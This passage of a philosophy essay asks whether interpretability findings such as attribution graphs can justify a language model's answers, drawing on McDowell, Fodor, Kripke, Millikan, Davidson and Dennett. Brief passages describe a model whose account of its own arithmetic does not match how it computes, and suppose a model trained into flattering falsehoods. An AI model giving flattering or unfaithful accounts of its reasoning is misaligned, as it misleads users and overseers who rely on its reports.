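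Fenoglio (2026) defends a categorical version of the answerability claim in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that when people talk with language models, all the normative activity is on the human side. Only people enforce standards of correctness and bear responsibility, and an output has whatever standing they give it. Fenoglio calls these conditions "structural rather than empirical" and expects them to hold however capable models become. To undertake a commitment is to have a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and no test of a model's behaviour could show that it has such a place. But Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an artificial system, so new institutions could perhaps overturn the answerability claim, although a better graph could not.

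McDowell is more cautious than the word "categorically" suggests. In his reply to Macdonald, he argues about where the burden of proof lies, and says he isn't trying to show that natural science could never account for rationality. Macdonald thinks McDowell has to show that the norms of reasoning differ from biological functions. McDowell answers that only a prejudice in favour of science makes naturalism the default view. His own default would be the older idea that human beings are unique among living things in being free. This gives his followers a presumption against mechanistic justification but not a proof.

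*A Second Naturalization for a Second Nature* challenges even the presumption. It argues that research into the causes of rational agency is not independent of the question of what rational agency is, so nobody can know in advance how scientific findings will change people's view of themselves.

### Laws, mechanisms and labels

Premise 2 also needs examining, because a graph contains no laws and so may not belong on the causal side of McDowell's contrast. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the causal explanations that interpretability researchers seek from explanations by general laws and from explanations by purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly describes mechanistic explanation as showing how a system's parts, their activities and their organisation produce its behaviour. The ideal gas law, by contrast, correctly describes how gases expand when heated, but it doesn't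 explain why they expand because it is only a general description.

Researchers check a graph by intervening, and some philosophers think a relationship is causal if it still holds when people intervene on it. On that account, "suppressing these features changes the answer" is a causal claim, though few people would call it a law of nature.

McDowell now contrasts rational explanation with every other kind, so the missing laws don't matter to him. But this makes premise 3 true almost by definition, because an explanation that leaves out responsiveness to reasons doesn't place a decision in the space of reasons. Premise 2 is still in dispute, and so is whether a graph leaves out responsiveness to reasons.

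Wright describes the realm of law as a domain without purpose or meaning, which we could describe completely without the vocabulary distinctive of minds. The published graph of the pre-eclampsia answer seems to fail this test, because its features are labeled with what they are supposed to be about. A normativist can reply that we could replace each label with a number. The arrows would keep their weights, and the answer would still change when researchers suppressed the same features, so the causal description doesn't need the labels. But without them, nobody could tell that the graph had anything to do with a diagnosis, and it would no longer look like a justification.

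Ayonrinde and Jaburi give criteria for when such a label is warranted. Activity in a network represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activity can misrepresent the property. To test for misrepresentation, researchers copy activity from an input that has the property into the processing of one that lacks it, and check whether the model becomes more likely to treat the second input as having it. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the Texas features with California ones and the model answered "Sacramento".

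That experiment shows that changing the activity changed the answer. But to say that the model mistook Texas for California, the researchers must already assume that the features are about states. A naturalist will reply that the features are about California because they are usually connected with texts about California, which is a causal fact. Whether that reply works depends on the meaning claim. Premise 2 therefore holds for a graph with numbers in place of labels, but for a labeled graph it depends on whether causes can determine what the labels mean.

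### The same argument about a brain

The argument works just as well if we replace "an attribution graph" with "a complete account of the doctor's brain", and normativists accept the result. Nerve cells understand no more than a vending machine does, so the comparison meant to show that computers don't follow rules applies to brains too.

The objection is therefore about citing mechanisms and gives no reason to treat machines differently from people. Anyone who thinks the doctor can justify her question but the model can't justify its answer needs a further premise about something the doctor has that the model lacks.

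Sellars would add that the doctor understands her own authority. She knows roughly when her judgement of a patient is worth trusting, and she shares with her colleagues an intention to judge by certain standards.

McDowell would add the doctor's upbringing, which taught her to ask whether a supposed reason is a good one, and her freedom. In his responses in Willaschek's volume, he left open how free actions could fit into a world of natural laws. In his reply to Macdonald, however, he is happy to say that nature contains two kinds of event, those that fall under natural law and those that don't because freedom is at work in them. If so, the doctor's question differs from the output of a network, which is a fixed mathematical function of its input. But this is a large claim to rest the difference on, and McDowell admits that he still has to say how free actions are related to the workings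 of people's bodies. Fodor rejects the whole idea in his review of *Mind and World* in the *London Review of Books*. He holds that everything that happens, "our being rational included", is a matter of natural things conforming to natural laws.

Brandom would add that the doctor and other people hold one another to what they say. Fenoglio draws on Brandom but goes further, treating a speaker's place in this practice as decisive and setting its abilities aside. Brandom thinks abilities matter too, as his example of the parrot showed. A parrot could not give a second opinion even if a hospital listed it as a consultant. A follower of Brandom should therefore require both the abilities and the place.

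Sellars, McDowell and Brandom would all add something about the doctor as a whole or about her relations with other people. Even a complete account of her brain would not describe it in those terms, so its absence from a graph is no evidence that the model lacks it.

### Why the entailment claim settles so little

The entailment claim is the hardest of the three to reject, because even a reliabilist can accept it. "This answer came from a reliable process" entails "this answer is justified" only when combined with her theory of justification, which is itself a claim about what justifies what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Allan Gibbard making the same point about ethics. He says that even if being good consists in being pleasurable, the statement that it does is still an ethical one.

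The claim is secure because it requires very little, which is also why it rules out very little. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain that words such as "right" and "justified" apply only where there is some standard. They also distinguish a reason that contributes to a verdict from the verdict itself. The fact that people are dying for lack of a doctor is a reason to give money to Doctors Without Borders, while the doctors' average height is not. To explain why the deaths count and the height doesn't, we need a moral theory, such as one about consequences or human dignity. The deaths don't provide that theory or determine what someone should do if she also has reasons to spend the money elsewhere.

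The same is true of the patient's blood pressure. As Schauer observes in a passage that *The Case Against Explainability* quotes, people who give a reason for a decision typically appeal to a rule or standard broader than the decision itself. When the doctor's standard is written out, her reasoning from the patient's condition has the same form as an argument that starts from the graph:

| | Starting from the patient | Starting from the graph |
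|---|---|---|
| Fact | She is 30 weeks pregnant and her blood pressure is 162/98 | The model's answer depended on its pre-eclampsia features |
| General claim | These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, which can disturb vision | Answers that the model reaches in this way are usually right |
| Standard | Doctors ought to check for dangerous conditions first | Doctors ought to follow a source that is usually right, unless they know better |
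| Conclusion | The doctor ought to ask about vision | The doctor ought to ask about vision |

Neither conclusion follows without the standard, so the entailment claim counts equally against both arguments. The argument that starts from the patient is still better, but only because doctors have much better evidence for its general claim than a single suppression experiment provides for the other argument's general claim.

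## Naturalists who explain norms by causes and history, and the problem of error

A naturalist can accept the entailment claim without giving up much, but the meaning claim threatens her position. If causes can't determine what a state means or which outputs are mistakes, science leaves out something that every thinker has. Reductive naturalists, whom McDowell calls bald naturalists, think science can explain meaning and correctness without appealing to norms, so they have to show that the meaning claim is false.

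### Fodor's reply to McDowell

Jerry Fodor made the reductive case in his 1995 review of *Mind and World* for the *London Review of Books*. He calls himself a "hairy naturalist" because he thinks the problems about mind and world are much harder than some earlier reductionists supposed. But he also thinks a complete psychology would tell the whole truth about what minds essentially are. If minds are essentially rational, rationality is a subject for psychologists, and philosophers can't declare it out of bounds in advance.

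Fodor complains that an unwary reader of McDowell might think somebody has shown that reduction fails, when nobody has. His complaint is fair, but it isn't evidence that reduction will succeed. Pietroski suggests that reduction may require less than McDowell supposes. Explanations by belief and desire may not fit strict laws, but they may fit laws that hold other things being equal, such as the law that people who expect a frost and want to avoid a flood drain their pipes. If such laws are enough, reasons may already belong to the realm of law. A normativist can reply that if a woman idly leaves her pipes full, people would say that she went wrong, whereas the law merely fails to cover her case.

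Fodor also attacks McDowell's distinction between excuses and justifications. Suppose a man can't help believing that he is looking at a tree, and he is. Psychologists can explain why people in his situation are reliably right by describing how light from the tree causes sensations, which cause minds like his to think that they see a tree. McDowell would say that this causal story excuses the belief without justifying it. Fodor suggests that such an excuse may sometimes be "all the justification that there is to be had". McDowell also argues that even if the story justifies the belief, it needn't supply the man's own reasons for it. Fodor answers that the man's reason for believing there is a tree is that he sees it, and his reason for believing that he sees it is that he does see it.

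McDowell could accept most of that answer, since he too thinks seeing a tree gives someone a reason. But he denies that the causal story *makes* it a reason. A thermometer also responds reliably, so Fodor's case depends on a causal account of what distinguishes a belief from a thermometer reading.

Fodor's last argument is that nothing outside the realm of law could affect anyone. McDowell writes of minds "resonating" to reasons and of upbringing that brings them "into view". Fodor thinks these are only metaphors and that, as far as anyone knows, people respond only to things that natural science can describe. McDowell can reply that reasons are causes too, but this doesn't explain how people come to be moved by good reasons rather than bad ones. McDowell's answer is that they learn a language. Pietroski finds this unilluminating because McDowell takes a language to be a store of wisdom about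 what is a reason for what, so learning one just is acquiring whatever it takes to respond to reasons.

### Reliable processes

Alvin Goldman had already built a theory of justification around reliable causes in his 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" He wanted to say when a belief is justified without using "justified", "good evidence" or any similar term, as a utilitarian explains right action in terms of happiness. His basic proposal is that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Good reasoning from false premises can lead to false conclusions, so for reasoning he requires that the premises be justified and that the process usually lead from truths to truths. He also allows for defeaters, so a belief loses its justification if the person had another reliable process available that would have made her give it up if she had used it, such as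 listening to the colleague who saw the nurse type the blood pressure into the wrong record.

Laurence BonJour replied in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that anyone could. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. Most people think it is irrational of him to believe this. Goldman can appeal to his condition about defeaters, because Norman would presumably drop the belief if he thought about how unlikely clairvoyance is. It is less clear that this explains why the belief seems irrational. Norman seems irrational because he can give no reason for his belief, and the archaeologist who recognised Toltec pottery seemed better off partly because her colleagues could give reasons for hers.

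Reliabilism has a further difficulty with neural networks. A process is reliable only if most of the beliefs it produces are true, so someone has to identify those beliefs. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) consider avoiding this problem by treating a network's outputs as evidence without supposing that they mean anything. For example, a network trained on photographs of stop signs blinks when given a new one, and people treat the blink as evidence of a stop sign, as they treat smoke as evidence of fire.

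Cappelen and Dever are sceptical because training shows only that the network responds to some complicated property that most of the stop-sign photographs had and most of the others lacked. Researchers can make the network respond differently by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. This response is a misclassification if the network detects stop signs, but if it detects the complicated property, it may have classified every photograph correctly. Cappelen and Dever are too pessimistic in thinking that training gives no reason to trust the network with new photographs, since people can test it on new photographs and count its errors. But to do so, they must already have decided what the network is supposed to detect.

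### Whether norms explain anything

Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, thinks that talk of a separate normative order explains nothing. As Dimitrakos (2020) reports in *Integrating first and second nature*, Turner wants to return supposed normative facts to the "ordinary stream of explanation". A sociologist who takes this approach might say that drivers stop at red lights because of their training, the fines, and their belief that they ought to stop. She has to mention the belief, but she would explain nothing more by adding that they really ought to stop. Turner also thinks that anyone who believes in a normative order must explain how merely causal events gave rise to it.

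Dimitrakos defends McDowell against the demand for such an account. A physicist, a chemist and a biologist can each explain the same brain in their own terms, and nobody expects the biologist to explain how life began before she explains anything else. Rational explanation may likewise be another way of explaining the same nature, in which case there is no second realm whose origin needs explaining. The comparison helps McDowell less than it seems to, because scientists can say a good deal about how chemical processes make up living ones.

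Dimitrakos concedes that the social sciences threaten McDowell more than biology does, since they aim to cover everything people do and believe. He therefore separates the question of whether science can explain a norm from whether people can do without it. For example, a sociologist who asks whether her data support her explanation can't answer by finding out what caused her to think so. Turner can agree that she needs to ask this and still deny that her answer describes a further realm of facts. That would bring him close to Sellars, who thought that norms express shared intentions.

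But Turner's kind of explanation relies on beliefs, as Goldman's theory does, and beliefs can be mistaken. If causes don't determine when a belief is mistaken, both accounts leave something unexplained.

### An adding circuit with 37 wrong answers

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. These sums are a good case for examining mistakes because everyone agrees on the right answers. For 36 plus 59, an approximate pathway gives the rough size of the sum and an exact one gives its last digit. The exact pathway relies on a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The researchers compare this feature to an entry in a lookup table, and say that the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have.

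The 6-and-9 feature also works where there is no plus sign. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the next period began at minute 6 and had to end at about minute 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

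The model's explanation of its method describes carrying the 1 and includes none of this. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but having learned to do them by a different process. So we can't find out which rule the circuit follows by asking the model.

The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see what each feature responded to. In an invented example, the model gets 37 of these sums wrong. Each time, the approximate pathway comes out too low and the answer is ten short, so that 47 plus 48 makes 85. Researchers trace every step that leads to 85, but their description also fits another operation, near-addition, which matches addition except that it gives ten less for those 37 pairs. Addition fits 9,963 of the model's answers, and near-addition fits all 10,000. If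 the model is carrying out the operation that best fits its answers, then it is carrying out near-addition and has never made a mistake.

Kripke's sceptic compared plus with quus, which differ only on sums the woman had not yet done. Near-addition is a stronger rival because it differs from addition on sums the model has done, and it fits the model's answers better. A common reply to Kripke is that the woman means plus because of how she is disposed to answer, even for sums nobody has given her. He answers that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. His more basic objection is that how she is disposed to answer doesn't settle how she should answer.

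In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom argues similarly against equating error with breaking a regularity. A creature's past behavior fits many regularities, and whatever it does next will fit some of them. Someone therefore has to say which regularity counts, and Brandom thinks this reintroduces a norm.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, apply the problem to trained models, comparing a model's training data to the woman's past sums. In their addition experiment, all the models were nearly perfect on numbers of the length they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Several of the six published remedies they tried changed the length at which this happened but did not prevent it. Barman and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not acquired the rule for addition. That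 conclusion is sensible only because they had chosen addition as the rule to test for.

A flawless circuit would not avoid the problem. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* that they fully verified a small model that adds whole numbers, leaving no known way for it to fail. To verify it, they had to compare it with addition, so they supplied the standard of correctness.

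### Two attempts to find the mistake in the circuit

Near-addition looks contrived, and a naturalist may say that addition is the better description because it is simpler and needs no list of exceptions. Kripke answers that simplicity helps people choose between two hypotheses about what the facts are, but they can't use it to determine what fact would make either hypothesis true.

Fodor's own theory of meaning is more promising because he looks for the difference in the causes themselves. Suppose a man sometimes says "cow" when he sees a horse on a dark night. He does so only because he says "cow" when he sees cows, but he would still say it about cows even if he never mistook a horse for one. Fodor thinks this one-way dependence makes the horse cases errors. The 37 sums seem to fit this pattern. The model outputs 85 only because it has a general method of adding, and it would keep that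 method if someone fixed the 37 answers.

However, correct exceptions can depend on a general habit in the same way. A calendar program might treat every fourth year as a leap year and use a separate step to exclude 1900 and 2100. The step would have nothing to exclude without the general method, but the method would still run without the step. Yet the program is right about 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years. An operation with exceptions can therefore have the same causal structure whether the exceptions are mistakes or refinements, and we need to know what the program is for to tell which they are.

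Kripke himself held that a use of "plus" is correct if it survives correction by the speaker's community. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly traces linguistic norms to the social function of language. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if being assessed by other people is enough, language models plausibly qualify, since people assess them both in training and in use. But correcting people means treating them as wrong, and a reductive naturalist still has to explain that in causal terms.

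### What the circuit was selected for

Teleosemantics is the theory that a state's meaning comes from its function, and its function from its history. It judges mental states by the kind of standard biologists apply to hearts, which exist because they pumped blood in earlier animals. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain why history is needed as well as causes. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without a fire isn't *wrong* about anything. Certain neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges, and natural selection favoured them for doing so. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

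Ruth Millikan, a right-wing Sellarsian, applied this idea to Kripke's problem. *Response to Kripke* (2020), a teaching handout on her argument, explains that she treats following a rule as having a purpose, so going wrong is failing to fulfil that purpose. Someone can have a purpose by representing it in her mind, but then there must be a right and a wrong way to apply the representation, which requires a further purpose. Some purposes must therefore exist without anyone representing them, and Millikan thinks biology supplies these.

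Millikan's example, in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), is the male hoverfly, which catches passing females by setting his course according to how fast their image moves across his eye. A sceptic could say that he really follows a bent rule, which is the same except that it requires him to destroy himself if the speed falls within a narrow range that no hoverfly has ever encountered. The bent rule fits everything hoverflies have ever done. Millikan replies that "it is not because their behavior coincided with that rule" that his ancestors caught females (quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare). The clause about self-destruction played no part in their success, so following it is not one of his purposes.

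Fred Dretske gave learning the role that evolution plays for hoverflies. A jay that gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly learns to avoid monarchs. A brain state that responds to their appearance now controls whether the jay eats a butterfly, because that state indicated something nasty. When the same state makes the jay refuse a harmless butterfly that looks like a monarch, the jay has made a mistake, and its own history explains why.

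This fits neural networks well, since training is a kind of selection. Training changes a network's connections whenever its output differs from the target, and connections that help tend to survive. The 6-and-9 feature presumably exists because it helped the model continue sums, tables and citations correctly. If so, that is its function, and outputting 85 is a failure to do what training selected the circuit to do. Near-addition fits the model's answers better, but it doesn't explain why the circuit exists, because training penalized the model wherever near-addition and addition gave different answers.

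Perhaps the 37 pairs never came up in training. The two operations would then have identical records, and the naturalist could rely only on Millikan's reply about the bent rule to tell them apart. It is a good reply, because an exception that never mattered can't explain why anything survived. A normativist may object that calling one explanation better than another is itself a normative judgement. But the naturalist needs only the fact that some things made a difference to the outcome and others didn't, and scientists in every field rely on facts of that kind.

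The account has the surprising consequence that two models can have identical attribution graphs even though only one of them has made a mistake. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact replica of him. The replica has no history, so on a strict teleosemantic view its brain states mean nothing. Now suppose someone fills a network with random numbers and happens to get an exact copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The copy would also output 85, and its graph would match the original's node for node, but 85 would not be a mistake. (An ordinary copy is different, because it inherits its structure from the model that was trained.) *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this easier to accept by suggesting that a system could acquire meaningful states once it began to interact with its surroundings and learn from feedback. But the random copy would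 still have made no errors on the day it appeared. So this kind of naturalist agrees with the normativist that nobody can find the mistake in the circuit alone, and she thinks it depends on the model's training history.

### When training rewards something other than the truth

Fodor was a naturalist but rejected teleosemantics. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which in their history were usually flies. He argued that selection for catching flies was also selection for catching small dark things, so it can't determine which of the two a frog's brain state means. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the same kind of answer as Millikan, which is that snapping survived because the things frogs caught were food, and their being small and dark did not help feed the frogs.

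For a language model, the corresponding question is whether training selected its answers for being true or for being what people usually write. The same paper imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. Without retraining, a model still answers "Warsaw". That answer succeeds at the task language models learn in their first stage of training, which is to predict the next piece of human text, because most people are still writing "Warsaw". Developers often then train a model on people's ratings of how helpful and honest its answers are. The paper argues that this gives the model a new task, at which "Warsaw" fails because people rate answers down for being false.

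The same problem can arise with the sums. Suppose the 37 wrong answers all come from a badly printed table that thousands of websites copied. A model that has had only the first stage of training does what that training selected it to do when it says that 47 and 48 make 85. The answer is false, but nothing has malfunctioned. Training on human ratings would change this only if the raters noticed the error, because it rewards answers that look true to them. Developers can instead use a program to check arithmetic, but nobody has such a program for most questions about patients.

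A teleosemanticist can reply that states inside the model may have a different function from its outputs. To continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography, a model might first represent the real capital and then depart from it. If researchers found features for 95 in the adding circuit and a later step that replaced 95 with 85, they could say that the model had represented the right sum but given a different answer. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* proposes an experiment for geography. Researchers would shift a model's internal activity towards the facts, or towards the statistics of words, where the two differ. For example, writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital. The shift that improved the model's performance more would show what the activity was for. Researchers did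 part of this experiment in 2023. When they pushed a model's internal representation of a city away from its true location, the model got worse at naming the country. But they didn't compare this with the effect of a shift towards word statistics.

We may know a network's objective without knowing what its outputs mean. Cappelen and Dever imagine a bank that trains a program to predict which borrowers will default, then retrains it to minimise the money lost through its decisions. The program now gets more of the defaults wrong, but Cappelen and Dever say it need not be making more mistakes, because its "yes" has come to mean that a loan is safe from *costly* default. Next the bank rewards the program only for the bank's overall financial health, and nobody can say any longer what it screens applications for. The answer "loans that will improve the bank's health" would be unhelpful, because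 a human adviser who gave it would be explaining why he uses his method without saying what the method is.

It is also unclear whose purposes determine a system's function. Cappelen and Dever list the designers' intentions, whatever corresponds to survival for the system itself, and the purposes of people and system together. For a pocket calculator these hardly differ. But suppose a company intends its model to be truthful and unwittingly rewards it for flattery. A flattering falsehood is then a malfunction if the designers' intentions fix the function, but a success if the history of rewards does. Millikan and Dretske's approach favours the rewards, because they explain why the model behaves as it does. A naturalist could choose the intentions because they give the more welcome result, but then she would be using a norm to decide what the function is.

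### From malfunction to "ought to be believed"

Coelho Mollo and Millière, following the philosopher Karen Neander, call the kind of normativity that functions provide "descriptive normativity". A cardiologist who says that a heart is failing compares it with what hearts are for, and nothing follows from this comparison alone about what anyone should do. If training selected the circuit for giving sums, descriptive normativity is enough to make 85 a mistake. This is a serious answer to the meaning claim, because it identifies errors by facts about selection that contain no norms. It works less well for the medical answers, because it is harder to say what the model's training selected those for.

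A system can work properly even when people ought not to believe what it produces. Rabbits run from rustling grass, though usually there is no fox. The rabbit's alarm system works as it should, because a needless run uses little energy and failing to run from a fox can be fatal. But a rustle is poor evidence of a fox. Similarly, a model that has learned to flatter may work as its training shaped it to, but that gives its users no reason to believe its compliments.

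Being correct also differs from being justified. A lucky guess is correct, and the doctor who trusted a mistyped blood pressure was justified before her colleague spoke up, although her belief about the patient's pressure was false. A naturalist can account for this difference by combining function with reliability, so that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that has the function of producing true beliefs, is working properly, and usually succeeds in the conditions that shaped it. This theory correctly counts the doctor's belief as justified and excludes the rabbit's alarms and the model's flattery. It improves on reliabilism alone and uses no normative terms beyond those that the history of selection has already explained.

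A normativist will ask why anyone ought to hold beliefs with that kind of history. Naturalists usually answer that people need true beliefs to get almost anything else they want. A doctor who wants her patient to recover ought to form beliefs in ways that lead to the truth, just as the woman who wants no flood ought to drain her pipes. But this makes the "ought" depend on what someone wants, and reasons for belief don't seem to depend on that. A man who doesn't care about sums still has good reason to think that 47 and 48 make 95, and no reason to think that they make 85.

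The naturalist can explain why people treat evidence as binding even on those who don't care about it. People depend on one another for most of what they know, so each has an interest in others respecting evidence, and parents and teachers train children to respect it. This history may well be true, but a normativist can accept all of it and still ask whether people are right to treat evidence as binding. The naturalist will reply that the history leaves nothing more to ask. More facts about selection or training won't show whether the naturalist or the normativist is right.

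## Naturalists who treat reasons and causes as two descriptions of one process

Other naturalists think the same process can be described both as someone acting for a reason and as one thing causing another, and that neither description makes the other unnecessary. They don't try to build norms out of causes. Sellars came close to this view when he treated norms as causally reducible but not reducible in meaning. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. If they are right, explaining a decision by a circuit need not compete with explaining it by reasons, and researchers can ask whether a particular circuit matches a particular piece of reasoning.

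### The reason someone acted on

Around 1960, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that even the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites a cause of his kneeling. Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" did most to change their minds.

Davidson's main argument concerns people who have several reasons for doing the same thing. Suppose a doctor knows that visual disturbances can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, and also that the checklist on the wall tells her to ask about vision. She asks only because of the checklist, though her medical knowledge would also justify the question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson thinks we can account for this difference between her reasons only by saying that one caused the action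 and the other didn't.

If so, causal evidence matters to rational explanation. We can think of good reasons for a language model to suggest asking about vision without knowing whether its answer depended on any of them. The suppression experiment in the pre-eclampsia case helps because it counts against the rival explanation that the model went directly from "headache" to eyesight.

For Davidson, a reason is a pair of mental states, a favourable attitude and a suitably related belief (Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*), such as a doctor's desire to catch dangerous conditions and her belief that a question may reveal one. Dancy would say that the doctor's reason is something about the patient, not a state of the doctor. But the argument still works on his view, because the patient's condition can't be what she acted on unless her belief about it affected what she did.

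To be the reason for an action, a desire and belief must also cause it in the right way. Davidson later imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows he would be if he let go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire and belief caused his hand to open, but he did not let go for a reason. Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

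A network could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its pre-eclampsia features merely triggered a stock warning about eyesight that the network gives whenever a prompt is alarming. Suppressing the features would change the answer, but the diagnosis would not be the network's reason for giving it. Researchers would have to trace the steps between the features and the answer to find this out.

### One event under two descriptions

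Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), starts from three principles that seem to conflict:

- Mental events have physical causes and effects.
- Where one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
- There are no strict laws for predicting and explaining mental events.

If a doctor's suspicion causes her to speak, the second principle requires a strict law, but the third seems to rule one out. Davidson answers that events cause one another however we describe them, but laws cover them only under suitable descriptions. In an example from his 1963 paper, a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another. No law connects events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13, but laws of physics may cover the same two events under other descriptions. Similarly, the doctor's suspicion may be an event in her brain, and laws may cover it when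 scientists describe it physically.

Davidson's theory of anomalous monism holds that thoughts and actions are physical, although nobody can reduce psychology to physics (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Anomalous Monism*).

Brink (2012), in *The role of normativity and rationality in establishing mental anomalism*, argues that Davidson's case for the third principle depends on his "constitutive ideal of rationality". To work out what someone believes, we have to interpret most of what she thinks and does as reasonable. If a doctor says that her patient's blood pressure is normal and that this makes her suspect pre-eclampsia, we wonder whether we misheard her. A physicist who gets odd readings doesn't question them on these grounds, because atoms aren't expected to be reasonable. Since mental and physical descriptions have to meet different standards, Davidson concludes that no strict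 law can connect them.

A normativist can accept most of this, because the vocabulary of reasons still has its own standards even if the same events also have causal descriptions. In the medical example, the pre-eclampsia features becoming active and the model coming to suspect pre-eclampsia might be the same event, if language models suspect anything.

Critics such as Jaegwon Kim object that this makes the mental description idle. If events cause one another by falling under physical laws, the fact that one of them is a suspicion may matter as little as the page on which a newspaper reported the hurricane. Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red suggests a reply. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses the example for another purpose. The bird pecks at a crimson target, but it would also have pecked at a scarlet one, so saying that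 it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading. "Because it was red" is less detailed but explains more. Similarly, the doctor would still have asked about vision if slightly different nerve cells had been active, as long as she still suspected pre-eclampsia. So the mental description isn't idle, but this doesn't show that the suspicion moved her because it was a *good* reason, which may be what a normativist cares about most.

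In *Causality in a McDowellian World*, McKay (2014) gives up the claim that the two descriptions apply to a single event. He thinks lower-level processes make up a person's acting for a reason without being identical to it, somewhat as marble makes up a statue. On either view, the two levels have to fit together somehow, and researchers can look for that fit in a neural network.

### The intentional stance

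Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do, which Zerilli describes in *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2022). From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we use what each part does, as someone might with a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and predict that it will do what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires.

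Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Its opponent can't calculate the flow of electrons through it or follow millions of lines of code. But if she assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win, she can rank its twenty or thirty legal moves from wisest to most foolish and expect it to play one of the best few. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict this way in a wide range of cases counts as having beliefs and desires. He sees little point in asking whether it has them literally or only metaphorically.

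An attribution graph belongs to the design stance, since it describes parts and what they contribute. From the intentional stance, the model believed that a woman was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, wanted to pick the most useful question, and picked a good one. These two accounts of the answer are compatible, just as a chess player and a programmer can give compatible accounts of a chess program's move.

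The intentional stance relies on an "ought", because the chess player has to know what a good move would be. Here Dennett is closer to McDowell than to Fodor, though McDowell insists on distinguishing real thinkers from machinery that we only describe as if it thought. The standard comes from the person making the prediction. If she expects a model to answer 95 and it answers 85, she will call that a mistake, but calling it a mistake doesn't explain what makes it one.

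Davidson and Dennett disagree about how much the inside of a system matters. Davidson holds that a reason must have caused the action it explains. Dennett looks for a pattern in what the system does, and doesn't require each belief to correspond neatly to something inside it. If researchers examined a chess program and found nothing like a plan to win, he could still say that it wanted to win, as long as that description still predicted its moves.

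### A test of whether two descriptions match

Geiger and colleagues give a precise way to ask whether a pattern of reasoning also exists inside a network. They point out that, in one sense, researchers already know every causal fact about a network, since they know its numbers and the arithmetic that combines them. But researchers want to know whether some simple algorithm faithfully describes this arithmetic or is merely a plausible story about it.

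The algorithm matches the network if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, we intervene on the network and translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms. In the second, we translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm. As an equation:

*τ*(Solve(*L* with *i*)) = Solve(*H* with *ω*(*i*))

Here *L* is the network and *H* is the algorithm, and both are causal models. The letter *i* stands for an intervention on the network, such as holding some neurons at a fixed value, and *ω*(*i*) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. "Solve" means working out the value of every variable, and *τ* translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The two models are "consistent descriptions of the same causal situation" when the equation holds for every intervention that has a translation.

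One example is the inference "high blood pressure and late pregnancy support pre-eclampsia". If we assume for simplicity that neither finding is enough alone, the algorithm is to suspect pre-eclampsia if and only if both are present. The next step is to ask about vision if pre-eclampsia is suspected and about appetite if it is not.

Suppose a network has a blood pressure feature with activity *b*, which is 4 if the prompt contains a report of high pressure and 0 if not. Its pregnancy feature has activity *p*, which is 3 for a late pregnancy and 0 otherwise. Its pre-eclampsia feature has activity *e* = *b* + *p* − 5, or 0 if that would be negative. The network outputs a question about vision if *e* is above 1, and a question about appetite if not. We translate *b* = 4 as "high pressure", *p* = 3 as "late pregnancy" and *e* = 2 as "pre-eclampsia suspected", and 0 as the absence of each.

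| Prompt | Intervention on the network | Result in the network | Same intervention on the algorithm | Result in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure, late pregnancy | None | *e* = 2, vision | None | Suspected, vision |
| High pressure, late pregnancy | Set *b* to 0 | *e* = 0, appetite | Set "high pressure" to false | Not suspected, appetite |
| Normal pressure, late pregnancy | Set *e* to 2 | *e* = 2, vision | Set "suspected" to true | Suspected, vision |

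In each row, the network's result translates into the algorithm's. The same is true of all the other prompts and interventions, so this network realises the pattern.

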